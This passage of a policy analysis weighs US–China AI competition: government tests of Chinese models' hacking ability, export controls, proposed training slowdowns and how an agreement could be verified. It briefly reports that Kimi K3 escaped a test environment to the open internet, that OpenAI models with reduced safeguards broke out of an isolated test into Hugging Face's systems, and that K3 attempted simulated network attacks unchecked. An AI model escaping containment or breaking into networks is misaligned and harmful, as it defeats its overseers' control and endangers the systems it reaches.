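These comparisons put GLM-5.2 at a disadvantage in one way. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters that Zhipu might add to its online service, while the American models had their usual filters on. But a malicious user would also run GLM-5.2 without those filters. Such a user could also remove the model's refusals, whereas the tests measure only how easy it is to misuse the model by prompting.

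UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot published its weights. They measured whether it could turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks and how far it could get through a simulated attack on a company network. The network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser attacks that reached the most serious outcome | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
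| Average steps completed on the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the whole network attack | – | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best two |

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The one complete attack shows that K3 can break into a small, poorly defended network without human help if someone gives it initial access. The simulation was easier than a real network because it had no defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. As in CAISI's other tests of ability, the American models ran without their outer filters.

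In August, K3 escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet, according to a letter from Congressman Ro Khanna published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). American labs had similar accidents. In July, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards got out of a test the company believed was isolated and into Hugging Face's systems. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. That seems right, and any lab in either country could make the same mistake.

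Khanna's letter was mainly about CAISI, where one director had lasted four days and the next had resigned after three months. The letter also cites press reports that the government stopped CAISI from publishing some assessments. CAISI, the US government's main source of independent information about Chinese models, is therefore less secure than its detailed reports suggest.

### Moonshot's limits on K3.1 Pro

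Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from parts of K3.1 Pro's training, including some of the reinforcement learning, but kept general programming tasks. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these limits, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). The limited version failed twice as often but kept most of the ability.

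Even with the limits, K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in the British tests published in December. General skill at programming and long tasks probably carries over to hacking, so removing the hacking data can only partly reduce a model's hacking ability.

Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard, it can publish any model that is no better at hacking than the best closed model. But the public cannot download closed models, so publishing an equally capable model could still give many more people access to dangerous abilities.

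### Who can slow the American labs

Because three US companies lead, the US government could delay the world's most capable models by dealing with very few people. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including those living in the United States, access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and customers in allied countries lost access without warning. The models returned on 1 July, and OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to a Lawfare analysis published in October.

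Export controls are a clumsy tool for safety. The order concerned who could use the models, but it neither required Anthropic to make them safer nor stopped it from training new ones.

Company leaders have also discussed slowing down. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* describes a letter from employees of American labs who want the industry to be able to slow down if necessary. OpenAI responded that the world might someday need to pace AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. In November he proposed mandatory testing and a ban on training or releasing models above certain levels of capability without matching safety improvements. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails.

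Three companies could probably agree on a slowdown more easily than twelve. But Meta and SpaceXAI are close enough to the three American leaders to take advantage of a slowdown, so even the United States would need a law or a wider agreement.

### Who could bind the Chinese labs

No Chinese company can negotiate for the others. If Moonshot promised to stop at a certain level of capability, MiniMax or DeepSeek could pass that level within months. Only the state could make all of them comply, and it has more control over the release of models than over their training.

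Companies already have to register a model before offering it to the Chinese public. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and computing clusters. Days later, an account affiliated with state media said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for publishing models and licensing them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The proposed rules would cover the transfer of a model itself, which cannot be reversed, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website or an API. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) argues that China has the means to hold back a dangerous model.

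Chinese courts also give developers a reason to be careful. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that the Supreme People's Court has said AI software providers are liable for harm only if they were at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe a higher duty of care when their systems act more autonomously.

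Beijing may not want to use these powers against its most successful companies. In July, Xi Jinping called for both openness and controllability in AI. Webster (2026) warns in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* against focusing only on openness, and thinks the government has not decided how to balance the two. Shen (2026) reports in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts said regulation might change soon.

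None of these measures would reveal a model that a lab trains only for internal use, because the registry excludes such models. Limiting training would require controlling chips. Beijing decides which Nvidia chips enter the country and could attach conditions to them. It has less control over the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which provide about a third of their compute. Since November, exporters have needed a US licence to supply many of those chips, so Washington could enforce part of an agreement without Beijing's help.

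### What the two governments have agreed

So far, the two governments have agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, both set up at a summit in Washington in September 2026, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the American proposal for the channel left out chip export controls.

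US treasury secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

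None of this limits what a lab may train or release. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI risks and keep the technology under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump rejected global rules on AI the same day (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

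### Do many labs make an agreement harder?

Having many labs makes an agreement harder in some ways. Beijing would have to watch more companies, and each would be tempted to cheat while its rivals held back. Local governments that have paid to attract a lab might protect it. A company far from first place has little to lose if the agreement collapses.

On the other hand, a treaty would be between two governments, however many companies each one regulates. Chinese labs constantly hire each other's researchers and would often hear about a rival's secret project, so the state would have a supply of informants. A single dominant lab with close ties to the leadership might be harder to restrain than any one of a dozen competitors.

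Verifying an agreement depends more on the size of the training runs than on the number of companies. If each chip ran as fast as in DeepSeek's V3 run, training Kimi K3 would take 10,000 H800 chips about 75 days. Those chips would be 0.35% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies had at the end of 2025. Including the experiments leading up to the model, the project might need 50,000 chips, or 1.8%. Inspectors could easily miss a project of that size, and several companies could run one.

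A model that took nine times as much compute would need about 450,000 chips for the same period, including experiments, or 16% of the total. Under the illustrative shares used earlier, only ByteDance and Alibaba would have that many, and they would have to take most of them from their other businesses. An agreement that covered only the largest projects might therefore involve two or three Chinese companies, while one that tried to stop more models like K3 would involve most of the field. Better training methods would reduce the number of chips needed for the largest projects, so more companies could undertake them.

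Mistrust may be a bigger obstacle to an agreement than the number of labs. In his September essay, Amodei asked the industry to slow down and Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China and crack down on smuggling. China's commerce ministry dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the pause Anthropic has proposed would work only if labs in both countries stopped together and could verify it. The analysis also treats the proposal as part of the company's political strategy. Amodei wants the chip controls so that the United States can risk slowing down, but they make his offer look to Beijing like a way of keeping China behind.

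### Would a US slowdown hand China the lead?

Anthropic's latest delay is a useful test of this claim. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects.

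*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. He also put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Anthropic's closest rival is therefore OpenAI or Google, and because neither stopped, Anthropic's pause hardly changes the gap between the United States and China. The AI Futures Project estimated that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

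Chinese labs took seven to nine months to match the American models of 2025 from o3 onwards. At that pace, a Chinese lab would match Claude Fable 5.2 between June and August 2027. If every American lab had stopped for six weeks, the stop would have used up 15 to 20% of that seven-to-nine-month lead, and the United States would still have been ahead when it ended.

American labs could also easily regain the lost time if AI is speeding up their research. In the earlier example, where only American progress runs at 1.7 times the old pace, they would restore the gap in about two months. A delay could even protect the American lead if better security stopped someone from stealing the next model.

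If every American lab stopped for as long as a year while Chinese labs continued at their recent pace, at least one Chinese lab would probably catch up. Chinese progress might slow too, because the labs would have no new American models to learn from, but it is hard to say by how much. Counting on Chinese progress to slow is riskier because China has many labs and only one has to catch up.

Amodei seems to accept the distinction between slowing down and stopping. In the November essay, he called a full pause infeasible and undesirable and insisted that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). On 6 December he added that the United States should pause only if China did too. He called the chance of that "very low" but wrote that "we should try" (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should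 only pause AI development if China does*, 2026).

### Objections to the race argument

In an essay about 2028, Anthropic makes the main case for staying ahead. It argues that the countries leading in AI will shape the rules for it and that democracies should not give up their advantage in compute. Critics reject different parts of that argument.

Some argue that safety measures wouldn't make the United States lose its lead over China. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that thorough safety testing might cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more that training a leading model could cost. Staff at AI labs thought that complexity and delays would raise this to about 1%. If 1% more cost meant 1% more time, a year's work would take less than four extra days. This is a good answer to people who oppose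 mandatory testing because of China, but it doesn't apply to a deliberate slowdown, which is meant to take time.

*America First* argues that only the United States can build a frontier model at present, and asks whether it could therefore slow down alone. The need for an agreement with China rests on the fear that China would otherwise overtake the United States. The figures above support the essay for a slowdown of a few months, but not for one of several years.

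A guest on the podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are* questions whether the United States and China are in the same race. American companies are betting on AI that can do almost anything a person can do at a computer, while China "is running a different kind of race", or several races. This fits Beijing's emphasis on using AI throughout the economy. But the guest also says China wants to keep pace with American models, and labs like DeepSeek could reach dangerous capabilities whether or not the government considers itself in a race.

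The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). That is much further than any of the companies want to go. An American lead measured in months could not cover a delay that long, so the plan would need China's cooperation and a way to check every lab able to train a superintelligent model.
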